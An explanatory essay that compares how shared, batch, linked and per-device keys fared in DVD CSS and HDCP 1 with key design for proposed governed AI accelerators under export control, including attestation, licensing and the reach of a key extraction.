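# Shared Secrets and Per-Device Keys: What Media Copy Protection Teaches About Key Design for Governed AI Chips

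## What keys do in copy protection and in governed AI chips

Copy protection is technology that film studios and electronics makers use to try to stop people from duplicating discs and video streams. Most systems encrypt the film and put the decryption keys inside licensed players, which the customer owns. Policy researchers have since proposed something similar for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A governed accelerator has a built-in mechanism that reports on its use or location, or limits its use, under rules that an outside party sets. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketched such a mechanism for data-centre chips under export control. That mechanism would also rely on keys inside hardware that somebody else owns and can take apart.

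Extraction is the unauthorized recovery of a secret from a device. Depending on how the maker arranged the keys, one extraction can compromise a single device or every device the maker has sold.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic key is a string of bits that controls a calculation, such as scrambling a file, so that only someone who has the key can perform or reverse the calculation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the standard vocabulary in a 2020 guide for federal agencies, *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*.

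A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts a file, so every party to the exchange must hold the key and keep it secret. If each pair among n parties has its own key, the group needs n(n−1)/2 keys, which NIST calculates as 499,500 for 1,000 parties. Giving every party the same key is tempting because it avoids the need for so many keys.

Public-key cryptography uses two mathematically related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret, but anyone may know the public key, because nobody can feasibly compute the private key from it. A journalist can print her public key in the newspaper, and readers can use it to encrypt tips that only she can decrypt. A thousand parties now need only a thousand key pairs for each purpose. In NIST's terms, the public key still requires protection of its integrity, though not of its confidentiality. If someone swaps the journalist's public key for their own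 before the paper goes to press, that person, rather than the journalist, will be able to decrypt the tips.

The same kind of key pair can also prove where a message came from. To make a digital signature, the signer computes a value from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the value was made from that message with the matching private key. A phone maker signs each software update this way, and the phone rejects the file if even one bit has changed.

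A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or thing. When a browser connects to a bank, it receives the bank's public key and a certificate from an authority. The browser already holds the authority's public key, which it uses to check the certificate. Revocation means declaring a key no longer valid so that others refuse it. For example, authorities publish lists of certificates they have withdrawn early. Renewal means replacing keys, certificates or firmware in devices already in use.

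All this checking starts from a component called the root of trust. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In a phone, a hardware root of trust is typically a small program and a public key that the maker fixes in the silicon. The phone uses them to check its operating system before starting it. Nothing checks the root of trust itself, so its misbehavior might go unnoticed, and NIST's guideline therefore recommends that it be secure by design.

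### Three jobs for a key in a governed accelerator

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For key design, sorting keys by what they do is more useful. A key can prove which chip sent a message, let the chip check a permission, or let the chip check its own firmware. Only proving identity requires the chip to hold a secret.

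That proof is called an attestation. It is a statement about a device's identity or state, signed with a key that the device holds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work for a report on computing use. The chip generates its own key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module. The verifier, which is the party or server that checks the attestation and decides whether to trust the device, receives the public key before any measuring begins. The chip then signs its usage measurements, and the verifier checks the signature against that public key. To check the chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

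The scheme works only if the private key stays on its chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who can read the key can load it onto a second chip elsewhere and let that chip answer the challenges, which leaves the owner free to move the first chip anywhere. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on the protected areas of processors known as trusted execution environments, sets out three assumptions that a verifier has to accept. These are that nobody with physical access can extract the root secret cheaply, that the attestation keys withstand side-channel attacks, which infer a key from traces such as power consumption, and that the manufacturer does not know the attestation keys. The last assumption is easy to overlook. A manufacturer that keeps a copy of every chip's key has all the secrets in one database, even if each chip holds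 only its own.

A licence is a signed message that permits a chip to run for a limited time or amount of work. The issuing authority signs it with a private key, and the chip keeps the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues summarise, the signature exposes counterfeits, a licence number that only counts upwards prevents reuse, and a device number ties each licence to one chip. None of those values is secret, and an owner who read them all still could not write a licence. The owner could instead try to change something on the chip, such as the stored public key, the counter, the meter or the circuit that slows the chip down when the licence runs out. If the change takes physical work, the owner has to repeat it on every chip.

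Designers could also build licences on a symmetric key, but the chip would then contain the key used to make licences. If all chips contained the same key, anyone who extracted it from one chip could license all of them. Public-key designs avoid this. In one that Ansari describes, the factory writes the public keys permanently into read-only memory.

The last job is checking firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. With Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, the maker signs each version and the machine checks the signature before it starts. Richardson (2025), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, a working draft for the Internet Research Task Force, describes the usual arrangement. The maker burns a public key, which can be as small as 32 bytes, into fuses in the processor, and the first start-up program uses that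 key to check the next one. Disclosing the key is usually harmless, but replacing it, deleting it or adding another beside it causes problems. So checking firmware needs no secret either, though a maker that also encrypts its firmware to hide the code must give the chip a key to decrypt it.

In practice, these jobs depend on one another. CNAS would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware, and its licence where the rules required one, were valid and up to date. The firmware check also protects attestation, because someone who gets rogue firmware past it may be able to make the chip sign false readings with its genuine key, without having to extract the key.

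### The owner as adversary

A studio presses the same encrypted disc for every buyer. The disc also carries the film's key in encrypted form, and the player uses its own secret keys to decrypt that key and then the film, all offline. A protected video link works similarly. Before the player sends a picture, it checks that the television holds keys from the licensing body, and the two devices then set up a key to encrypt the signal. Encryption normally protects two parties who trust each other from an eavesdropper between them, but here the eavesdropper is the customer, who owns the disc, the player, the cable and the television, and can open any of them at leisure.

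An AI chip maker faces the same kind of customer when a shipment is diverted. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. At the time, exporters and US officials had no reliable way to tell who held a chip after export. Ansari notes that export controls in general presuppose an ability to detect diversion through third countries but do not provide it. A signing key in each chip might provide that ability, but a smuggler who has the chip also has physical access to the key.

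Most work on chip security has aimed to protect the user's data from other people. O'Gara and colleagues stress that the users of governed chips could be the attackers, with resources up to those of a state. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to defeat the mechanism, including a company that merely wants to evade a regulation. It warns that commercial versions of these security features do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

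Limiting what a single key unlocks should achieve more for AI chips than it could for films, because computing power cannot be copied as a film can. Someone who extracts one player's key can decrypt a film once and post the copy for the whole world, after which it hardly matters how secure the other players' keys are. A smuggler who defeats one accelerator gains the use of only that accelerator, unless the same key also unlocks others.

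### Key arrangements and the reach of an extraction

Makers can distribute secrets among devices in four main ways:

- A fixed global secret is the same in every device, or in a large class of devices, and nobody can change it after manufacture.
- Linked keys differ from device to device, but the issuer computes all of them from one master secret, so that enough of them together reveal it.
- A batch key belongs to one production batch or model of chip and to no other. Richardson gives the example of smartphones: makers load one key pair into a large batch, so that a phone can prove its model without letting anyone track the individual handset.
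- A per-device key is one that the maker or the device generates independently, and it reveals nothing about the key of any other device. The secret in a mobile phone's SIM card is a familiar case.

The reach of an extraction is the number of devices whose protection fails because someone extracted one secret. In a fleet of N chips with a fixed global secret, the reach is N. With a batch key it is the size of the batch, and with a per-device key it is one. Linked keys have no single reach, since it stays small until an attacker has collected enough keys and then jumps to N.

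If the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case had been answering location challenges with independent keys, the smuggler would have had to extract all 2,400 keys before stand-ins could answer for the whole shipment, whereas one extraction would have been enough if the chips had shared a fixed global secret.

Giving each device a different key does not guarantee that one extracted key compromises only one device. *MID-033*, an entry in a catalogue of defences for embedded devices by the US research organisation MITRE, recommends factory keys that are unpredictable as well as unique, because an attacker who can guess the pattern needs no second extraction. Unique keys may also depend on a shared secret. To put a key into a device securely, the factory needs a key already there, and a blog post by the chip-design software company Cadence describes building a global key into the design and using it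 to load each device's unique key. If that loading relies on the global key for secrecy, anyone who extracts the global key and has recorded the loading can read the unique keys too. Richardson lists a related method, in which the chip vendor and the factory agree on a secret beforehand and derive device keys from it. A good one-way derivation keeps an extracted device key from revealing that secret, but a leak of the secret at the factory would still expose every key derived from it.

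All four arrangements also have an issuer key, the private key an authority uses to sign licences, certificates or firmware. It is kept outside the devices, so nobody can extract it from a chip. If it leaks from the issuer, however, every device that trusts it is exposed, even if each device has its own independent key. Richardson notes that the maker may then have to install new public keys in every device. If the compromised key is the one that authorises updates over the network, that can mean recalling every unit or replacing the hardware. The draft cites a leaked key of the computer maker MSI as evidence that such leaks already happen.

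Reach doesn't measure how hard each extraction is or how much harm each compromised chip can do. If an attack on per-device keys takes an hour per chip, a patient smuggler can still extract the keys from a warehouse full of chips. O'Gara and colleagues consider a rule that caps how many accelerators may work together, and observe that a few compromised chips could pass training results between clusters that the rule is supposed to keep apart. Even a reach of one may be too high for a rule like that.

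## How many devices one extracted key exposes in theory

Suppose a maker has sold N accelerators and a smuggler extracts the secrets from m of them. The number of accelerators that lose their protection depends on m and on how the maker arranged the keys.

### Reach after one extraction and after many

If all N chips share one fixed secret, a single extraction exposes all of them. If the maker instead divides the fleet into B equal batches, each with its own secret, one extraction exposes N/B chips. Extractions from m different batches expose mN/B chips, and a second extraction from the same batch exposes no more. With independent per-device keys, m extractions expose m chips. With linked keys, m extractions also expose m chips while m is below a threshold k, but k extractions expose all N.

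When batches differ in size, one extracted key exposes more chips on average than N/B, because a chip picked at random probably comes from a large batch. If batch i contains nᵢ chips, the expected reach is the sum of the nᵢ² divided by N. For a million chips, that is 500,000 chips if the two batches are equal and 820,000 if one has 900,000 chips and the other 100,000. A maker with one best-selling model therefore gains little from giving its minor models separate keys.

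The same arithmetic applies to pay television. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a Microsoft paper on file sharing, observes that a provider's exposure to piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a session key, the short-lived key that unlocks the broadcast. The paper argues that cable operators are safer than satellite operators because cable makes it cheaper to send different signals to small groups.

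The table below assumes a million chips, a hundred equal batches and a threshold of 40. The last column shows how many extractions an attacker needs to expose 10,000 chips, roughly the scale of unauthorised use that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) aims to prevent.

| Arrangement | Exposed by 1 extraction | Exposed by 39 | Exposed by 40 | Extractions needed for 10,000 chips |
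|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed global secret | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Batch keys | 10,000 | up to 390,000 | up to 400,000 | 1 |
| Linked keys | 1 | 39 | 1,000,000 | 40 |
| Independent per-device keys | 1 | 39 | 40 | 10,000 |

Batch keys can do even less against smuggling than the table implies, because a smuggler only needs to unlock the chips he has. If the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case all came from one production batch, one extraction would have unlocked the whole shipment, as with a global secret. If the maker had instead assigned its hundred keys to chips at random, each key would have covered about 24 of the smuggled chips, and the smuggler would have needed about a hundred extractions to unlock them all.

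The formulas also apply to a stolen issuer key. Petrie recommends separate licence-signing keys for different batches of chips, which reduces the number of chips one stolen key exposes from N to N/B.

### Linked keys in Blom's scheme

Despite their apparent weakness, linked keys solved a storage problem. *An Optimal Class of Symmetric Key Generation Systems* (Blom, 1985) describes a way for any two users of a network to share a key that no third user knows. If users stored these keys directly, each user in a network of n would need n−1 of them, which is impractical when n is large. Blom instead gave each user a small amount of secret data from which to compute them all.

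A central authority fills a square table, or matrix, of k rows and k columns with secret random numbers. The matrix is symmetric, so the number in row 1, column 2 equals the number in row 2, column 1, and so on. Each user has a public list of k numbers, called a vector. The authority multiplies the matrix by this vector and gives the user the result as a private key. When two users want to talk, they exchange public vectors. Each multiplies the other's vector by their own private key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Because the matrix is symmetric, both get the same number.

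If D is the master matrix and v is a user's public vector, that user's private key is u = Dv. User A computes u_A · v_B, user B computes u_B · v_A, and both equal v_Aᵀ D v_B.

In a small example, the master matrix has the rows (3, 5) and (5, 7), and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Device A has the public vector (1, 0), so its private key is (3, 5). Device B has the public vector (0, 1), so its private key is (5, 7). A combines its private key with B's public vector to get 3×0 + 5×1 = 5, and B combines its private key with A's public vector to get 5×1 + 7×0 = 5. They now share the value 5 without having sent it.

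An attacker who extracts A's key learns the first row of the matrix and, by symmetry, the first column. The bottom right number is still unknown and could be anything from 0 to 10. If a third device, C, has the public vector (1, 1), then B and C share the value 5 plus that unknown number. The attacker cannot tell which of the eleven possibilities is right, so A's key doesn't help in listening to B and C.

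When the attacker extracts B's key as well, he has both rows and can do anything the authority can. For example, he can make a private key for (1, 1) by adding the rows modulo 11. The first entries give 3 + 5 = 8 and the second give 5 + 7 = 12, which reduces to 1, so the key is (8, 1). With A, the forged device computes 8×1 + 1×0 = 8, and A computes 3×1 + 5×1 = 8. Because the results match, A cannot distinguish the forged device from one the authority issued.

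Larger versions behave the same way. Blom chose the public vectors so that in any set of k, none is a combination of the others. Fewer than k cooperating users then learn nothing about the keys of other pairs, but k users together learn every key in the system. Each user must store k secret numbers, which Blom gives as the minimum for that threshold.

The designer can therefore raise the threshold by using more memory on each chip. With 56-bit numbers, a chip would need only about 17 kilobytes for a threshold of 2,401, one more than the number of chips in the Malaysian shipment. But the threshold stays fixed while the fleet grows, and an attacker can accumulate keys from different thefts, including keys from chips that no longer compute anything.

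### HDCP 1 and the forty keys

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player or computer and a screen. Its first generation, HDCP 1, used a scheme very similar to Blom's. Each device has a public vector of 40 bits, exactly twenty of which are ones, and a private key of 40 secret numbers, each 56 bits long. During the handshake, each device adds up its own secret numbers in the twenty positions where the other's public vector has a one, and keeps the last 56 bits of the sum. The calculation is the same as in the small example, with 40 in place of 2 and 2⁵⁶ in place of 11. About 138 billion such public vectors exist, so the licensing body would not run out of different keys, but it computed all of them from one master secret, which amounts to a 40-by-40 matrix.

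Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues (2001), in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, showed that anyone with 40 suitable key pairs could recover that matrix in a few seconds on a desktop computer. The weakness is that the calculation is linear, meaning it only multiplies by known numbers and adds. Each extracted key therefore supplies one linear equation about the secret numbers of any other device. *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), illustrates this with four-number keys. Four conspirators each imagine a handshake with a victim and write down the result the victim would have to get. That gives them four equations in four unknowns, which they can solve with school algebra without touching the victim's device.

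The forty pairs have to be suitable because some public vectors are redundant. In the small example, a device with the public vector (2, 0) would have the private key (6, 10), which is twice A's key and so gives an attacker no new information. Crosby and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of HDCP vectors to test how often redundancy would be a problem. They found that 29.5% of sets of 40 were sufficient, as were 77.3% of sets of 42 and 99.9% of sets of 50. HDCP devices send their public vectors to whatever connects to them, so an attacker can check that forty devices form a suitable set before opening any of them.

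An attacker might not have to open any devices. Crosby and colleagues point out that he could reverse engineer forty software players or become a licensee. The licence agreement offered manufacturers 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, and at that rate forty pairs come to $64. The licensing body was in effect selling its master secret to every customer.

HDCP transmitters had to check a revocation list before sending video. The list could stop a device that used a known stolen key, but an attacker could still use revoked keys as equations to solve for the matrix. Someone who has solved for the matrix can pick a public vector that is not on the list and compute a private key for it. He can also build a receiver that repeats back whatever public vector the transmitter has just sent and computes the matching private key. The protocol did not require a device to detect that its partner had sent back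 the device's own public vector, so no revocation list would catch such a receiver.

Crosby and colleagues found that certificates would have accomplished very little. If the licensing body had signed every public vector, an attacker could no longer have invented new ones, but he could still have computed the private key of any genuine device from its certificate, and then eavesdropped on the device or cloned it. Likewise, if an issuer computed AI chips' attestation keys by a linear scheme like HDCP's, certificates would not stop someone with the master secret from impersonating any chip in the fleet.

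A size limit partly explains HDCP's design. Its designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, and the smallest off-the-shelf circuit that Crosby and colleagues found for RSA, a standard public-key method, needed 18,000. AI chips don't face this limit. Petrie cites a circuit for elliptic-curve signatures, a more compact public-key method, with fewer than 9,000 gates, a negligible addition to a chip with 80 billion transistors. Nine years after the cryptanalysis, somebody posted what appeared to be the HDCP master key online. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explained that this key let anyone generate valid device keys.

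### Excluding single players from a disc

Revoking keys is harder for discs than for cables, because a player that never goes online can receive the list of revoked keys only from the disc itself. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) shows how to encrypt a message so that every player can read it except those the studio excludes.

Both of the paper's methods arrange the players in a binary tree, which sorts them into groups of one, two, four, eight and so on, up to a single group of all players. In the simpler method, every group has an independent random key, and each player stores the keys of all the groups it belongs to. The studio encrypts the film with a content key. It then encrypts the content key separately for groups that together include every player in good standing and no excluded players, and puts the results in a header on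 the disc. With 2²⁰ players, or about a million, each player stores 21 keys, but excluding 1,000 players can take about 10,000 header entries.

The subset-difference method shortens the header by using groups of the form "everyone below this point except everyone below that one". With eight players, the studio needs one entry to exclude player 3, covering everyone else. To exclude players 1 and 3, it needs three entries: one for the first pair without player 1, one for the second pair without player 3, and one for the whole tree without the first four players. Excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries, so excluding 1,000 players takes at most 1,999. In simulations, the method averaged about 1.25 entries per excluded player.

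Each of the 2²⁰ players now belongs to about 4.2 million groups, far too many for it to store a key for each. The studio instead picks a random starting value, called a label, for each branching point. A one-way function turns each label into a key and the labels of the two points below. Each player receives the labels of the points that hang just off its own path up the tree. From these it can compute the key of every group that includes it, but not the labels on its own path, which it would need to read an entry that excludes it. With N players, each stores ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1 labels. For 2²⁰ players, that is 200 + 10 + 1 = 211.

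Many of these keys are computed from common labels, but the scheme has no threshold like Blom's. Naor and colleagues show that even if all the excluded players pool everything they store, they learn nothing about the content key, as long as the underlying ciphers are sound. DVD Audio discs reserved 3 megabytes for the header, which let the scheme then in use revoke about 10,000 devices. Naor and colleagues calculated that the subset-difference method could revoke up to 250,000 in the same space.

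The studio can exclude a player only once it knows that someone has extracted that player's keys. Until then, the stolen keys open every new disc. They will always open discs made before the exclusion, because nobody can change the header on a disc that a customer already owns.

### A content key for everyone and a licence for one chip

However the studio writes the header, every entry contains the same content key, because the disc has room for only one encrypted film and every player in good standing has to be able to decrypt it. To avoid a common key, the studio would have to encrypt the film separately for each player, so a disc for a million players would need a million copies. Anyone who extracts the content key from one working player can therefore publish it, and it will decrypt every copy of that disc. Revoking the player afterwards only keeps it from getting the content keys of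 future discs.

A licence for a chip doesn't have this problem, because it has only one intended recipient. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example licence that allows one named chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about six days at two billion cycles a second. Any other chip would reject the licence because the name doesn't match, so the owner could post it on the internet without giving anyone else any computing time.

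This only works if the chip's device number is hard to change. Petrie warns that if chips have no device number, or if owners can easily rewrite it, one licence could work on thousands of chips. That would be as bad as losing a batch key, even though the attacker had extracted no secret.

Petrie's 2025 design uses fresh random numbers instead of a permanent name. Each chip has many small locks, and each lock generates a random 128-bit number whenever it needs permission to continue. The authority signs a licence for that number only. Petrie considers a million chips with a thousand locks each, licensed twice a day for five years. That comes to about 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matches one of them is about 10⁻²⁶. (Petrie's own figures are ten times higher because of a multiplication error.) The calculation assumes that the random number generator works properly,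 which Petrie concedes is difficult to verify.

### Copying a film and unlocking a chip

Biddle and colleagues distinguish weak copy-protection systems, where breaking one player reveals something that lets other people break theirs, from strong ones, where that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Independent per-device keys make a system stronger in this sense, but that isn't enough to protect films. The paper argues that someone always manages to copy a popular film, and that if people have fast connections and want to share it, everyone who is interested can soon get it. Princeton CITP's *DarkNet* (2002) summarises the problem as "break once, infringe anywhere".

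Nobody can copy an unlocked accelerator in this way. Its owner can rent it out over the internet, but customers who use it at the same time have to share its capacity.

Suppose ten million players are in use, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of reaching someone who will extract the film and post it. The chance that nobody posts it is about e⁻¹⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000, so the studio will almost certainly lose control of the film. If ten million accelerators with independent keys face the same odds, the authority should expect to lose control of ten chips, far fewer than the 10,000 that Petrie worries about. The same defence could therefore be adequate for chips even though it is useless for films.

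This explains why Petrie gives priority to attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips over those that need delicate work on each one. The 2025 design is meant to increase the work per chip even further. Each lock controls a small but essential part of the calculation, so an attacker has to defeat most or all of them, without damaging the surrounding circuits, to make even one chip useful.

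### When unlocking one chip is like copying a film

If governed chips share a secret or have linked keys, breaking one gives the attacker something he can use on the next, contrary to what the argument for chips assumes. A 32-byte key is much easier to copy than a film. Once somebody posts a global secret, every owner of a governed accelerator has what he needs to break his own. It then doesn't matter that nobody can copy the chips, because the buyers already have them.

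A method of attack can spread in the same way, even if every key is different. Biddle and colleagues describe how the code that defeated DVD encryption spread worldwide through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. For AI chips, the equivalent could be a flaw in the firmware. Petrie notes that if the manufacturer has signed and released one vulnerable version, owners can keep exploiting it on every chip they last updated before that release. Independent keys limit how many devices a stolen key exposes, but not how many a published exploit can compromise, so the number exposed by one extracted key is only a lower bound on the number an attack can reach.

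Someone who extracts the attestation key of one registered chip could load it into a thousand unregistered chips, which would then all present the same identity. Strictly, the key's reach is still one, since only one genuine chip has lost its protection. Whether the key is useful in the other thousand depends on whether the verifier notices that one chip seems to be in many places or doing more work than one chip could. HDCP is a small example of a missing identity check, since it failed to detect a device that repeated its partner's identity.

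The comparison also changes when the attacker wants data rather than computing power. Suppose a company sends its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, only to chips that attest to being genuine and secure. An attacker who extracts one chip's key can pose as that chip, receive the weights and copy them as freely as a film. Independent keys don't contain the damage from this extraction, because the attacker needs only one copy of the weights. O'Gara and colleagues list leaked intellectual property and unauthorised access to data among the things that governance mechanisms on chips must prevent.

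The company has an advantage over the film studio because it can choose how many chips receive the data. Biddle and colleagues limit their pessimism to material distributed to thousands or millions of anonymous customers, and expressly exclude military and industrial secrets. If the weights go to 10,000 chips instead of ten million, and each chip again has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak falls from near certainty to about 1%. A leak would still expose the whole model, whereas if only computing power were at stake, the same odds would mean an expected loss of one hundredth of a chip.

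If a smuggler unlocks enough accelerators to train a dangerous model, the finished model is data that he can copy without limit, and locking the chips again will not remove the copies. Independent keys force him to extract a key for every chip he needs, so the protection depends on how many chips the training takes and how quickly he can extract their keys.

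## The record of shared and linked keys on DVDs and in HDCP 1

The Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted films on DVD, used batch keys, and HDCP 1 used linked keys. The keys of both systems eventually became public, and the systems' owners had to decide what to do about devices that customers had already bought.

### Four hundred keys to the same film

Toshiba and Matsushita developed CSS in 1996 because the film studios refused to put films on DVD without copy protection. A studio encrypted each film with a title key and the title key with a disc key. It then encrypted the disc key separately with each of the several hundred player keys in the system and put all the copies on the disc. A player used its own key to decrypt the matching copy of the disc key, then used the disc key to decrypt the title key and the title key to decrypt the film.

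CSS had about 400 player keys, according to *Declaration of John J. Hoy* (Hoy, 1999), a sworn statement by the president of the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licensed CSS. Each licensee received its own set, and manufacturers stored the keys in a chip or hid them in the code of a software player. *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* (Touretzky, 2001), an expert statement for the defence in a DVD lawsuit, explains that any one valid player key was enough to decrypt the film on a disc.

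Each player key was a batch key, found only in one company's products. But dividing the players into batches did not limit the damage from an extracted key, because every disc accepted every batch's key. AI chips would have the same problem if the verifier accepted any valid batch key from any chip, since a smuggler could then use one stolen key to impersonate any chip in the fleet. A stolen key exposes only its own batch if the verifier checks that each chip responds with the key of the batch it belongs to.

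There may also have been far fewer batches than 400. Schurmann, Andersen and colleagues (2006) examined the key area of DVDs for *The Rise and Fall of DVD Encryption*, a student project at Aarhus University, and found only 32 different player keys in use, each repeated 12 or 13 times. A witness before the United States District Court (2000) in New York estimated in July 2000 that manufacturers had sold about 5 million players. If those players were spread evenly over 32 keys, each key served about 156,000 players, compared with 12,500 if there were 400 keys.

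### From one player key to all of them

The licence required licensees to keep the keys secret. A licensee could show them to only three employees unless it told the licensor who else needed them, and a violation could cost it $1 million. Software companies also had to disguise the keys in their programs. But the licence did not bind customers, and anyone with a copy of the program and enough time could study it. In 1999 somebody extracted a player key from a software player by Xing Technology.

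Hoy reports that DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs with Xing's key, first appeared on 25 October 1999 on the website of Jon Johansen, a Norwegian. The studios sued people who distributed the program and won in New York in 2000. An appeals court affirmed the judgment in 2001, according to The IT Law Wiki.

DVD CCA's predecessor had begun licensing CSS around 31 October 1996, so the system had been in use for almost exactly three years. Hoy later tested how much the program depended on Xing's key. The copied film would not play when he blanked out that key's entry in the data from a disc, but it played properly when he blanked out all the other entries instead.

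With a sound cipher, the studios would have had only one key to worry about. But CSS keys were just 40 bits long, which *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) attributes to US export rules on encryption. There are about 1.1 trillion possible keys of that length, and Schurmann and colleagues estimated that a 2006 computer could try them all in less than a day. The cipher's design made the search much shorter still.

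Each disc stores its disc key encrypted under different player keys, so someone who has used Xing's key to obtain the disc key can compare it with the other encrypted copies to find the other player keys. With a good cipher, the attacker would still have no better method than trying every key. In CSS, the comparison reduced the search for each player key to about 65,000 steps, which Schurmann and colleagues put at about 20 milliseconds on their computer. At that rate, 400 keys would take eight seconds, plus some checking against other discs to rule out false matches.

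An attacker could also recover the disc key without Xing's key. Each disc also contained the disc key encrypted with itself, so a player could check that it had decrypted the key correctly. Stevenson found he could compute the disc key from this check value alone in under 18 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium III. He concluded that the films would have been unprotected even if every manufacturer had locked its player keys securely in hardware.

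According to Touretzky, people had recovered all the player keys by the end of 1999, and later programs found the title key directly in less than a minute. The player keys may well have been independent when the licensor created them. In practice, the weak cipher made them less secure than HDCP's linked keys, because an attacker on HDCP had to collect about forty. Today's 128-bit and 256-bit ciphers rule out this particular search, but a weakness in the calculations that use a key can still expose it, even if the key is independent.

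### Discs and players that nobody could change

CSS had a form of revocation. If a player key leaked, the studios could stop encrypting disc keys with it, and the leaked key would not open new discs. The studios did this with Xing's key, and Touretzky notes that players relying on it could no longer play new films. This affected honest customers as well as pirates. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) describes this as the general difficulty with revoking a whole class of devices, and suggests that studios and manufacturers may be unable to bear the consequences.

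Revoking Xing's key did not protect discs already in people's homes. Once the other player keys became public, revocation could not protect new discs either. Dropping one key would leave hundreds of other published keys that still worked, and dropping them all would produce a disc that no player could read. Schurmann and colleagues note that the designers had provided no way to replace the keys in a player. Replacing the weak cipher would also have required new players.

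Companies could still replace the protection on products that nobody had bought yet. Electronics companies had planned to launch DVD Audio in December 1999, but Hoy reports that the major music companies refused to rely on a "compromised" system. The electronics companies postponed the launch by at least six months to develop new protection. AI chip makers can likewise replace a protection system only until the first chips ship.

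### Nine years of warning for HDCP

In November 2001 Crosby and colleagues presented their method of reconstructing HDCP 1's master secret from about forty device keys, and called the flaw "fundamental" and impossible to work around. Crosby knew of at least four independent discoveries of the flaw, and said his own took twenty minutes and used forty-year-old mathematics. The threat of legal action discouraged the people most likely to report a flaw. Crosby wrote that he did not expect to analyse any more such systems while the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law against circumventing copy protection, remained unchanged.

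HDCP was deployed despite the warning. In 2006 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* that Hollywood's plans for high-definition television seemed unchanged. He thought it virtually certain that the master secret would become public within a few years. In his view, the designers could have avoided the problem by using Diffie–Hellman, a well-known key agreement method whose equations nobody knows a practical way to solve.

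In May 2010 US regulators also came to depend on HDCP. Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out* recounts that the Federal Communications Commission let studios disable older, unencrypted connections for films shown on television before their DVD release. Some people with working equipment could therefore not watch those films, and the studios relied on HDCP to protect the remaining connections.

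Somebody posted the master key online on 13 September 2010, nearly nine years after the paper. Three days later a spokesman for Intel, whose subsidiary licensed HDCP, confirmed to Dark Reading that the key was genuine (*Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*).

How the poster got the key has not been established. *HDCP Master Key Revealed*, which solafide posted on the technology site Slashdot the day after the key appeared, said there was no word on the method, and neither Felten's analysis nor Intel's confirmation explained it. Some headlines at the time called the key "leaked" and others called it "cracked". Someone could have taken it from the licensing body, or computed it from device keys by the method Crosby and colleagues had described.

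### Why the revocation list could not help

A revocation list names individual bad keys, so it works only if attackers have a limited supply of them. Cablefax's *The High Def Security Crack* explains that studios would have had to put HDCP's list on new Blu-ray discs or in broadcasts, and that an attacker could make a new key whenever the studios blocked the old one. The attacker could calculate that key in moments, long before customers bought discs with the updated list.

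A forger could also copy the public vector of a real television. If the licensing body revoked that vector, it would also lock out the customer who bought the television.

The licensing body could have chosen a new master secret, but keys computed from it would not have matched those in existing devices. A new player would also have needed an old key to work with an old television, which would have left it open to attack with the published secret. HDCP 2 was designed separately and did not repair HDCP 1.

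### What the leak changed, and what it did not

HDCP stayed in use anyway. Felten wrote for Princeton CITP that it no longer provided security, but he expected little effect on consumers. He thought mainstream manufacturers would keep licensing it because it had been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

The security writer Bruce Schneier was more cautious in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010), calling the ramifications unclear and quoting a report that HDCP, unlike CSS, required custom hardware. On that view, Hollywood had less to fear from a downloadable program than from black-market manufacturers. Several readers replied that software could decrypt the video if it didn't have to do so in real time, or that a programmable chip would be enough.

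Pirates also had little use for HDCP's key because they had an easier source. The cable carries the film uncompressed, and two hours of uncompressed high-definition video at 24 frames a second takes up about a terabyte. Readers of Schneier's post pointed out that people were already copying the much smaller compressed version from Blu-ray discs. The leak's effect may have been modest only because another part of the system had already failed, so it is weak evidence that a published master key is harmless.

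The need for hardware would be less of an obstacle to a chip smuggler than to a film fan. The fan has to decide whether one converter box is worth the trouble, but a smuggler with thousands of diverted accelerators can spread the cost of designing a device over all of them.

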